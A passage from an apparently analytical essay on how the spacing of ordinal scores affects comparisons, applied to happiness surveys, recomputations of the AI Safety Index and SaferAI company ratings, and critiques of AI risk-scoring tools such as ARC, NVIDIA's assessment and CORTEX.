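If these shares rose from each answer to the next, they would be the best scores. But the first is higher than the second, so the analyst pools adjacent violators, merging neighbouring categories that are in the wrong order. Merging the first two gives 76.8%, which is still above the third's 69.0%, and merging all three gives 72.6%. The rest are in order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.31 and 1, and they give the largest t, 1.05. Agresti and colleagues note that it makes no difference which violation the analyst merges first.

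Starting from the smokers' shares instead gives scores of 0, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 and the smallest t, −0.81. Either group can have the higher mean because the nonsmokers were more likely to feel strongly either way. Of the nonsmokers, 11% strongly disliked the advertisement and 25% strongly liked it, compared with 8% and 20% of the smokers. No set of increasing scores brings t near the usual cutoff of about 2. A larger sample might well reveal a difference, so Kimeldorf and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that the two groups responded in the same way.

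When one group dominates, pooling finds the scores that make its lead look most convincing, but not those that make it look least convincing. The least convincing result always comes from a two-group cut-off, which scores every category below some point 0 and every category above it 1. This is because the t statistic depends on a correlation whose numerator is linear in the scores and whose denominator is convex. Its weakest value therefore lies at a corner of the set of possible scores, and the corners are the cut-offs. Four categories have only three cut-offs, so the analyst can try them all.

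In the second example, juvenile courts in a New Mexico county dealt with 152 boys and 156 girls in one of four ways, ranging from counselling and release to referral to court. Wherever the four outcomes are split into milder and more severe, a larger share of the boys got the more severe ones. For instance, 59% of the boys got something more severe than counselling, compared with 31% of the girls, and 20% went to court, compared with 4%. For any scores that increase with severity, the t statistic for the girls' mean minus the boys' is between −5.85 and −4.22, so the difference is always highly significant.

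The third example is less clear-cut. It compares two ulcer treatments with 32 patients each:

| Treatment | Ulcer grew | Less than two-thirds healed | At least two-thirds healed | Healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Treatment B dominates, so its patients did better on average under any increasing scores. But t ranges from 1.42 to 2.51 depending on the spacing, and the difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level only when t exceeds 2.00. Equal spacing gives 2.36. The lowest value comes from counting only complete healing, which 11 patients reached on treatment B and 6 on the other treatment. A doctor who cares only about complete healing has weaker evidence for treatment B than one who also values partial healing.

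For the two AI systems, t lies between −1.04 and 1.32 for any scores that increase with the risk tier. The largest value comes from separating Low from the other tiers, and the smallest from separating Critical from the others. The choice of scores can change which system is ahead, but it can't make the difference significant, because the cutoff is 2.02. This calculation treats the 40 results as independent. If both systems took the same 20 tests, a paired comparison would be better.

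The idea also works for correlations between two ordinal ratings. In a table Sampson reports of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, the correlation is between 0.24 and 0.50 for any increasing scores applied to both generations. An analyst could compute the same range for two evaluators' ratings of the same AI models to see whether their agreement depends on the spacing.

### Ruling out absurd spacings

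Requiring a result to hold for every increasing set of scores can seem too strict. The scores 1, 1.001, 1.002 and 100 are increasing, but they make Low and High almost equal. Nobody would choose them for a risk scale, so a reversal that occurs only with them is no reason for concern.

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, raise this problem for choices about money, where a utility function takes the place of the scores. One option pays a million dollars with a probability of 99% and otherwise nothing. The other pays one dollar for certain. Neither dominates, because someone who had no use for more than one dollar would take the certain dollar. To prefer the certain dollar, a person would have to value the first dollar about 99 million times as much as the average later dollar. Leshno and Levy rule out such extreme preferences, and say that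 one option almost stochastically dominates another if everyone with the remaining preferences would favor it. They acknowledge that the cutoff for an extreme preference is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment.

For risk tiers, the analyst can limit the gap ratio, so that no gap may be more than r times as large as any other. The spacing least favourable to the current leader then sets the gap to 1 wherever the leader has the larger share, and to r wherever the other system does. The order can reverse once r exceeds

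reversal ratio = (sum of the leader's advantages in share) / (sum of the other system's advantages).

The reversal ratio for A and B is 0.20/0.15, or 1.33, so their order can flip if the largest gap is just over a third larger than the smallest. A ratio of 20 would be much more reassuring. With dominance, there is no reversal ratio because the denominator is zero.

Limiting how much the gaps between scores can differ can also resolve an ambiguous result. In the ulcer trial, if no gap is more than twice as large as any other, the smallest possible t rises from 1.42 to 2.18, so treatment B's advantage is significant under every allowed spacing. Kimeldorf and colleagues mention a similar restriction, in which the second gap is at most twice the first. Pooling doesn't work with such limits, but other algorithms do.

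Kimeldorf and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the set of possible scores leads to each verdict. If every way of dividing the scale into three gaps is counted equally, A comes out ahead of B in 53% of cases. This confirms that the comparison is close, but counting them equally gives absurd spacings as much weight as sensible ones.

Limits on gap ratios also have a weakness, because they are centred on equal spacing. In the earlier example, the judged losses of 0, 1, 4 and 20 have a largest gap 16 times the smallest, so a limit of 2 would exclude them. If the tiers describe harms that differ by orders of magnitude, equal spacing may itself be absurd. It is better to ask experts for a range, such as the fewest and the most Medium results that would be as bad as one Critical result, and to set a separate limit for each gap.

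### How uneven scales are in practice

Economists have had a similar argument about happiness surveys. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) conclude that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. They reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using transformations they consider plausible.

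Bond and Lang's argument also covers differences within categories. As Bond told Purdue University (2019), a broad category can hide differences in how happy people are. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed within each group. Bond and Lang show that the order of the means can still reverse unless the two groups' variances are exactly equal.

To see why, suppose that group 1 has the higher mean μ but the smaller variance σ². Now replace happiness h with e^(ch), which stretches the top of the scale. Each group's new mean is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), so the order reverses once

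c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

If the means differ by 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 1.2, the order reverses once c exceeds 1. At c = 1, each extra unit on the original scale multiplies happiness by about 2.7. Judging whether this is plausible requires evidence about people beyond the ratings themselves.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, reply that reversals require people to use the answer scale very unevenly, while the evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

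Kaiser and Lepinteur put numbers on this. Their measure of unevenness is

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation),

with the total range held fixed. C is 0 for equal spacing and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the adjustments. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, about 36% said they had meant the spacing to be equal, and few had a C above 0.5. A different method, which compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave an average of 0.14.

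They also recomputed 28,522 regression coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of the coefficients, some set of increasing scores could reverse the sign, but only about 25% reversed when the spacing was as uneven as the surveys had found. Even 25% probably overstates the risk to published findings, because 81% of the coefficients were for control variables and weren't printed in the papers. Among results that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5% level, almost none reversed with that much unevenness.

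So Bond and Lang are right that order alone often can't settle a comparison, but the survey evidence favours Kaiser and his co-authors on whether the reversals are realistic. The sizes of effects are much less certain than their directions. In American data, equal spacing implies that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the unhappiness of being unemployed. Allowing a C of 0.2 widens this to a range of $186,000 to $312,000.

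The AI comparison is fragile even by this lenient standard. The least uneven scores that make A and B tie are about 1, 1.82, 2.89 and 4. Their C is 0.09, roughly half the unevenness of the average survey respondent.

However, a result that survives a C of 0.2 isn't necessarily safe when the categories are risk tiers. People who see the numbers 0 to 10 have an obvious reason to space them evenly, but people who read a description of mass casualties don't. Reasonable ways to score harm can have a much higher C, such as 0.38 for the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 0.71 for the judged losses of 0, 1, 4 and 20.

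Differences within a tier may also matter more for risk than for life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur got almost the same regression coefficients from whole-number answers as from a continuous scale, which suggests that differences within their categories mattered little. But the Critical tier has no upper limit, so A's one Critical result could be far worse than all three of B's. Dominance and reversal points are both based on the assumption that results in the same tier are equally bad. If they aren't, the analyst should describe the Critical results individually.

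### What to report

Kimeldorf and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest and largest statistics along with the scores that produce them. Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend stating whether any increasing scores can reverse a result and how uneven the scores would have to be. For a comparison of average tiers, a short table can hold most of this:

| Item | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Tier profile (Low, Medium, High, Critical) | A: 5, 9, 5, 1; B: 9, 4, 4, 3 |
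| Shares at or above Medium, High, Critical | A: 75%, 30%, 5%; B: 55%, 35%, 15% |
| Equal spacing | A ahead by 0.05 |
| Reversal point, other gaps equal | Top gap more than 1.5 times the others |
| Reversal ratio | 1.33 |
| Range if no gap is more than twice another | From B ahead by 0.06 to A ahead by 0.19 |
| Range for all increasing scores | From B ahead by 0.30 to A ahead by 0.60 |

Both ranges keep Low at 1 and Critical at 4. If these two scores weren't fixed, multiplying every score by ten would make the ranges ten times as wide.

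The profile matters most, because readers can apply their own scores to it. It also shows, whatever the spacing, that A reaches Medium more often, while B reaches High slightly more often and has three times as many Critical results. If someone still needs a single ranking, the analyst should choose reasonable scores, as Graubard and Korn advise, before seeing which system those scores favour.

To check a ranking, the analyst only has to compare each company with the next one down. For nine companies, that means eight comparisons instead of 36. If none of the eight reverses within the chosen limits on the gaps, the whole ranking holds. If one does, the report should show those two companies as unranked relative to each other, and the analyst also has to check the companies around them.

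## Recomputing published AI safety grades

Outsiders can check most of the arithmetic in the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The scorecard shows each of the nine companies' letter grades by domain and overall score to two decimal places. The seven reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate anything that depends on them.

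### From letters to a score and back

Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. The institute converts their letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, then averages the six domains and turns the averages back into letters.

These are the American grade-point values:

| A+ | A | A− | B+ | B | B− | C+ | C | C− | D+ | D | D− | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
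| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The grade points are close to equally spaced. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but the gap between D− and F is 0.7, about twice as large, because whole letters are one point apart and a minus subtracts only 0.3. This larger gap matters here because 18 of the 54 domain grades are Fs.

In the last step, the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it is 0.04 short of a B−. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's score for risk assessment as 2.54, which is also closer to a B− than to the C+ in the table. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would have an overall letter grade one step higher. OpenAI is one of the six, and the full report grades it inconsistently. The table gives it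 a C for 2.28, while the text under "Overall Rankings" gives it a C+.

A published letter grade shows the lowest average score a company could have received. A C+ means at least 2.3 but less than 2.7, and an F means from 0 to just under 0.7. If three reviewers give a company an F, a D− and a D, the average is 0.57 and the published grade is an F, even though two of the three gave a passing grade.

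The same rule affects headlines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had received failing overall grades, but xAI's score of 0.65 was only 0.05 below a D−. xAI would have reached a D− if every reviewer in a single domain had raised its grade by 0.3, the usual distance from a D to a D+.

### Recomputing the ranking from the letters

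These are the published letters:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
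| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Letter grades could be matched to the wrong company, because the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets list the companies in a different order from its scorecard. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their places on the scorecard. The scorecard seems to be right, since the institute's two-page summary has the same columns and the full report repeats each domain's letters under the company names. The reviewers' comments also match the scorecard. They mention a failing grade for xAI in current harms, and slightly higher framework grades for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams.

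The next table shows the average letter grades on three scales. The first uses the index's own values. The second has 12 equal steps of 0.358 between F at 0 and A+ at 4.3. The third has the same end points, but its steps shrink steadily towards the top, so the step from F to D− is 12 times as large as the step from A to A+.

| Company | Published score | Letters, index values | Letters, equal steps | Letters, wide gaps at the bottom |
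|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.39 | 3.27 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 2.85 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.73 | 2.62 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

All three sets of values give the same ranking of companies from their letters, and it differs from the published ranking only in putting Alibaba Cloud fifth and Z.ai sixth. Any other increasing scores would also give this order, because in all eight neighbouring pairs the higher company's six letters, sorted from best to worst, are at least as good in every position as the lower company's. For example, OpenAI has B−, C+, C+, C, C, D+ and Google DeepMind has B−, C+, C, C, C−, D.

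Ratios between scores are much less stable than ranks. Anthropic's published score is 8 times Mistral's. In the recomputed scores, the ratio is 22 when the letter grades keep the index's values, 30 with wide gaps at the bottom of the scale, and 40 with equal steps.

Changing the weights of the domains can also do what changing the spacing can't. For five of the eight pairs, the higher company has an equal or better letter in every single domain, so no choice of weights would put the lower company ahead. The other three pairs all depend on how much current harms counts. It now makes up 17% of the total. With the index's letter values, and the remaining weight split evenly among the other five domains:

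- Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta if current harms counted for more than 39%.
- DeepSeek would pass xAI if it counted for more than 36%.
- xAI would pass Z.ai if it counted for less than about 11%.

A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably give current harms, the category that covers benchmark scores, watermarking and user privacy, less than 11% of the total weight. xAI then scores higher than Z.ai under the index's own values for each letter grade. If the grades are equally spaced instead, xAI scores higher only when current harms count for less than about 9%.

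### Why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud

Z.ai's published score is 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87. Yet they have the same letter grades in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has a higher grade in governance, a D− against an F. Scores calculated from the letter grades alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead by 0.12.

Every company's published score is higher than the average of its letter values, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). The institute must therefore have averaged the domain scores before turning them into letters, and rounding down in that conversion can explain the gaps. Z.ai has the largest gap because it has three Fs, and rounding down to an F can take almost 0.7 points off a domain score.

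These invented domain scores reproduce every letter and both totals:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.45 | 0.40 | F, F |
| Current harms | 1.80 | 1.75 | C−, C− |
| Safety frameworks | 0.85 | 0.85 | D−, D− |
| Existential safety | 0.40 | 0.30 | F, F |
| Governance | 0.60 | 0.75 | F, D− |
| Information sharing | 1.18 | 1.17 | D, D |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | D−, D− |

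Here Z.ai is slightly ahead in four domains, but none of those leads is large enough to change a letter grade. Alibaba Cloud leads in governance by only 0.15, but the two companies' scores fall on either side of the grade boundary at 0.7.

The same reasoning can be used to check the overall scores of all nine companies. Each letter grade limits a domain score to a range, so a company's six letters limit its overall score to a range. That range is 0.57 to 1.07 for Z.ai and 0.68 to 1.12 for Alibaba Cloud. All nine published scores fall within their ranges. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade instead, Z.ai's overall score could have been at most 0.82 with the same letters, below the published 0.88.

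A misplaced letter grade in the governance row could also produce the puzzle, but the puzzle can be explained without one. More importantly, a lead of 0.01 is meaningless. If one reviewer had raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D− in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.7/(7 × 6), or about 0.017, and it would have ranked fifth.

### What the reviewers' grades could change

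The dominance result applies to the published letters, which are rounded averages. The ranking uses scores from the individual grades, so a different spacing of those grades might still change the order.

Suppose two reviewers give one company a C+ and an F in a domain, and give another a C− and a D−. Under the index's values, the second company has the higher average, 1.20 to 1.15. With equal steps, a C+ is six steps above an F, a C− is four and a D− is one, so the first company has the higher average, 3 steps to 2.5. The index would show both companies as a D in that domain, and readers of the scorecard could not tell that the companies' order depended on the spacing.

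The published scores limit how much a change to equal steps could alter companies' overall scores and rankings. With the end points fixed at 0 and 4.3, a D− would drop from 0.7 to 0.36, a fall of 0.34. Every other grade would fall by less or stay the same. So whatever grades the reviewers gave, a company's overall score would fall by between 0 and 0.34, and two companies more than 0.34 apart could not change places.

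This means that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38), Google DeepMind's over Meta (0.69) and Meta's over Z.ai (0.44) cannot reverse. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) and the leads between companies ranked next to each other in the bottom five (all 0.22 or less) could in principle reverse, although there is no sign of this in the letter grades except between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many reviewers gave each letter, without naming the reviewers.

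The index therefore supports a broad order in which Anthropic is first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are next, Meta is a clear fourth and five companies are well behind. The exact places within the bottom group deserve little attention. This order describes only how the panel judged the companies' safety practices. The institute says it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and choosing different scores wouldn't change that.

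### Changes from one edition to the next

Rank changes can look larger than the score differences behind them. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh among its key findings. In the winter edition, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek ranked fourth to seventh, in that order (Fortune, 2025), and all four had a D.

If the institute also rounded down in the winter, those four companies all scored between 1.0 and 1.3. Meta would then have gained between 0.02 and 0.32 points to reach 1.32. It would have reached fourth place without any improvement, because every company now below it scores less than 1.0. xAI would have lost between 0.35 and 0.65 points, so close scores alone don't explain its fall in the ranking.

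OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. A C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI now scores 2.28, so its score could have dropped by as little as 0.02.

None of this uncertainty comes from the spacing, and some of the changes may not come from the companies' conduct. The institute added two indicators to current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. xAI also failed to return the company survey for the first time since the first edition, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. To get a clean trend, an analyst would need to have the same reviewers grade the old evidence on the new indicators.

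### A scale with deliberately uneven steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses percentages instead of letters. It rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, and its raters could choose from seven levels:

| Score | How well the framework meets the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Doesn't mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses it partially |
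| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it excellently |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The gaps are 10, 15, 25, 25, 15 and 10 points. SaferAI says it uses smaller steps at the ends because telling absence from a minimal mention takes more precision than telling the middle levels apart.

That is a good reason to have more levels near the ends, but it doesn't show how much each level is worth. A company's first vague mention of a problem might be worth almost nothing, or it might be the hardest step to get it to take. Still, SaferAI's raters see the percentages next to the descriptions when they choose a level, so the gaps are part of their judgement instead of something an analyst adds afterwards.

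SaferAI computes four dimension scores as weighted averages of criterion scores, and the four count equally toward the overall score. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta was fourth with 21% and Google DeepMind fifth with 20%. Meta led Google DeepMind by only one point, so these two companies are a good test of whether the spacing of the scores affects the ranking.

The risk identification dimension covers how companies list known risks, look for unknown ones and work out how harm could happen. A criterion's share of the dimension is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the groups it belongs to. For instance, a precise method for modelling risks is 70% of a group that makes up 40% of risk modelling, which is 40% of the dimension, so its share is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 11.2%.

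| Criterion | Weight | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the known risks | 20% | 25 | 75 |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Looks for unknown risks (two criteria) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes risk models | 16% | 50 | 25 |
| Defines a precise method for modelling risks | 11.2% | 50 | 10 |
| Has outsiders validate the risk models | 8% | 25 | 0 |
| Puts severe and probable risks first | 2.4% | 25 | 10 |
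| Uses findings from adversarial testing | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, SaferAI's steps** | | **23.2** | **22.4** |
| **Total, equal steps** | | **27.1** | **24.3** |

Spacing the seven levels equally gives scores of 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind grows from 0.8 points to 2.8. Google DeepMind's highest score, 75 for covering known risks, drops to 66.7, while none of Meta's scores falls.

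A small change in the other direction would put Google DeepMind ahead. If SaferAI had valued "well" at 80% instead of 75% and left the lower levels alone, Google DeepMind would lead by 23.4 to 23.2. It has the only score above 50 in the table, so its total depends on how much better "well" is than "moderately". The order can change because neither company scores at least as high as the other on every item.

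The raters' judgements matter even more than the spacing here. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion partially or moderately. If a rater lowered Meta's score for its modelling method from 50 to 25, Meta's total would fall by 2.8 points to 20.4, putting it behind even with SaferAI's own spacing.

In risk governance, another of the four dimensions, equal steps reduce Meta's lead from 3.1 points to 2.7. So the recoding doesn't consistently favour one company, and Meta stays ahead in both dimensions.

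Ratios change here too, even though 0% has a clear meaning on this scale. SaferAI calculates what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. For risk identification, this hypothetical score is 47%, twice Meta's score. With equal steps, it barely changes, to 46%, but Meta's score rises, so the ratio falls to 1.7. SaferAI's statement that companies could nearly triple the median overall score, from 18% to 54%, also depends on its spacing.

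### Why the two assessments disagree about Meta

SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind far ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32. The different scales don't explain this disagreement, because Google DeepMind has the better letter in all six domains of the institute's index. It would therefore rank above Meta under any spacing of the letters and any domain weights.

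Much of the disagreement comes from scope. SaferAI rates only what companies commit to in their frameworks, while the index also covers areas such as safety research, whistleblowing and harm that products have already done. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard broader than SaferAI's, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The index's safety frameworks domain is a fairer comparison because it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Google DeepMind got a C in that domain and Meta got a C−, only one step lower. Because of rounding, their scores could differ by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6.

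Google DeepMind is still ahead in that domain, so scope can't be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute had its own reviewers assign the scores and let them weight the indicators as they liked. SaferAI used fixed weights and marked companies down for language that leaves them free to change their minds, which it found more often in Google DeepMind's framework than in Meta's. SaferAI also finished its assessment before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, while the index includes evidence up to June 3. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a one-point lead in the earlier scores is weak evidence of where the two companies stand now.

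Changing the weights alone, and not the seven levels, could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in SaferAI's ranking. Google DeepMind leads Meta in only one of the four dimensions, scoring 27% to Meta's 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. It would lead overall if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

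## Averaging and multiplying tiers in risk scoring tools

Organisations also score the AI systems they build or use, usually to decide how much checking each one needs. In one scheme, a system in the lowest tier needs documentation and audit logs, while one in the highest tier may need board approval.

### An average with an override

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, designed that scheme for AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. The user scores an agent 1 (Low), 2 (Medium) or 3 (High) on twelve dimensions, such as how many people a failure could affect, how sensitive the agent's data is and whether anyone can undo its actions. ARC averages the scores and also records the highest. The user separately picks an autonomy level, from L1, where a person directs every action, to L5, where people can only watch. These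 are the rules for the final tier:

| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5 |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5 |

Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also move borderline cases from Low to Medium.

Using the average alone would miss serious problems. An agent with eleven Lows and one High averages (11 + 3)/12 = 1.17, and so does an agent with ten Lows and two Mediums. Liu and colleagues include a decision-support system as one of their examples. It averages 1.42, below the cutoff for Medium, but ARC still rates it High because it handles regulated data, such as medical records.

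But with this override in place, the average never affects the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores above 1, and any such score already makes the agent Medium or High. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps separate Low from Medium, but it never does under their rules. It would if they let agents with a few Mediums stay Low. With the cutoff at 1.5, an agent with five Mediums and seven Lows would then be Low, and one with six of each would be Medium. Equal spacing would do no harm in that case, because an average of Lows and Mediums depends only on the number of Mediums.

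The spacing between scores would matter if a company used the average to decide which High agents to review first. In the illustrative profiles, a tool-using agent has two Highs, nine Mediums and a Low, and averages 2.08. A physical agent, such as a self-driving car, has four Highs, three Mediums and five Lows, and averages 1.92. If a High scored more than 4 points instead of 3, the physical agent would be reviewed first.

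The override also has a drawback, because one mistaken High is enough to put an agent in the top tier. Suppose an agent deserves no Highs, but the user has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each dimension. With twelve independent ratings, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might discourage useful products, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

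Adding scores instead of averaging them can let many harmless items outweigh a serious one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) addresses this in a score for AI agents at financial institutions. The score adds up the tools an agent can use, weighted by severity, but caps the total so that an agent can't reach a higher tier just by having many tools.

### Taking the highest score

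In the first stage of its risk assessment, NVIDIA rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and keeps the highest rating rather than averaging them, according to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). A general-purpose model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5 for capabilities. If it has no intended industry and users reach it through a simple interface, it gets a 1 for both intended use and autonomy. Its average is only 2.33, but its final score is 5, so an independent committee has to approve a detailed assessment. A model with a final score of 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit, and one with a 3 needs only documentation and periodic reviews by engineers.

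NVIDIA's rule, like the FIPS 199 rule for government computer systems, doesn't require equally spaced scores, but it assumes that the same number is equally serious on every scale. NVIDIA gives a 3 to healthcare as an intended use, to molecule discovery as a capability and to a non-deterministic agent as a level of autonomy. If molecule discovery is as serious as a 4 on the other scales, the rule assigns such models to the wrong level of review.

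### Why multiplication needs a real zero

Risk scoring tools often multiply a likelihood rating by a severity rating. This resembles the formula for expected loss, which is the probability of an event times the loss it would cause. That formula is sound, but replacing the probability and the loss with tier numbers causes problems.

Suppose the three likelihood tiers mean 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the three severity tiers mean 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. Each cell gives the product of the tier numbers, followed by the expected deaths:

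| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1; 0.01 deaths | 2; 1 death | 3; 100 deaths |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2; 0.1 deaths | 4; 10 deaths | 6; 1,000 deaths |
| High likelihood (3) | 3; 1 death | 6; 100 deaths | 9; 10,000 deaths |

Low likelihood with High severity scores 3 and means 100 expected deaths. High likelihood with Low severity also scores 3 but means one expected death. Medium likelihood with Medium severity scores 4, although it means only 10 expected deaths.

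Unequal gaps are only part of the problem. Where the numbering starts makes no difference to a ranking by averages, but it can change a ranking by products. If the likelihood tiers were numbered 3, 4, 5 instead of 1, 2, 3, they would still be in order and equally spaced. But Low likelihood with High severity would now score 3 × 3 = 9, and Medium with Medium would score 4 × 2 = 8, so their order would reverse. For a likelihood score L and an impact score I, adding c to every likelihood gives

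(L + c) × I = L × I + c × I,

which gives impact extra weight. Multiplication therefore needs a real zero as well as the right gaps. A likelihood of 0 has to mean that the event can't happen, and a likelihood of 2 has to mean that it is twice as likely as a 1.

NVIDIA multiplies in the second stage of its assessment, where each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

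Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2. A "high probability" hazard therefore counts as only four times as likely as a "very low probability" one. Duration and speed of onset together stand for severity, so the formula has no term for the amount of harm. It rates the sudden, permanent loss of one file as just as severe as the sudden, permanent loss of a thousand lives. The document's own template for disinformation gives a score of 49, which the formula can't produce. The closest possible scores are 48 and 64. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a score matters less than comparisons between risks, but the wrong gaps between ratings or the wrong zero point can reverse those comparisons.

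### A curve on top of the product

CORTEX is a more elaborate tool. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 kinds of vulnerability. They rated likelihood from 0 to 5 by how often each kind appeared, and impact from 1 to 5, then put the product through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I).

The constant k controls how steeply the curve rises, and the published values correspond to k = 0.12. U makes up 35% of the final score by default. The rest comes from five ratings of the setting, such as how closely regulators oversee the system and how much risk remains after safeguards.

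The curve dampens high-risk combinations because it flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues say that it amplifies them. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. The second increase adds 0.014 to the final score, slightly less than a rise of 0.1 in the rating for remaining risk, which runs from 0 to 1, would add.

The curve always rises, so it also keeps the products in the same order. All 29 vulnerabilities in the main table have the same five ratings for their setting, so their final ranking is the same as the ranking by L × I, including any mistakes in it.

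One of those mistakes comes from a likelihood score of 0. Feedback-loop abuse has an impact of 4, but its product is 0, so it ties for last place with a vulnerability whose impact is 2, even though the incident data include three cases of feedback-loop abuse. CORTEX also has a simulation stage for uncertainty, but it varies each likelihood by up to 10% of its value in either direction, so a likelihood of 0 stays at 0.

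The starting point of the likelihood scale affects other rankings too. Model extraction, in which someone copies a model, has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, so its product is 6. Reinforcement misalignment, in which training gives a model the wrong objective, has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, so its product is 5. If the likelihood scale ran from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, the products would be 9 and 10, and misalignment would rank higher even though neither danger had changed.

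### What research on risk matrices found

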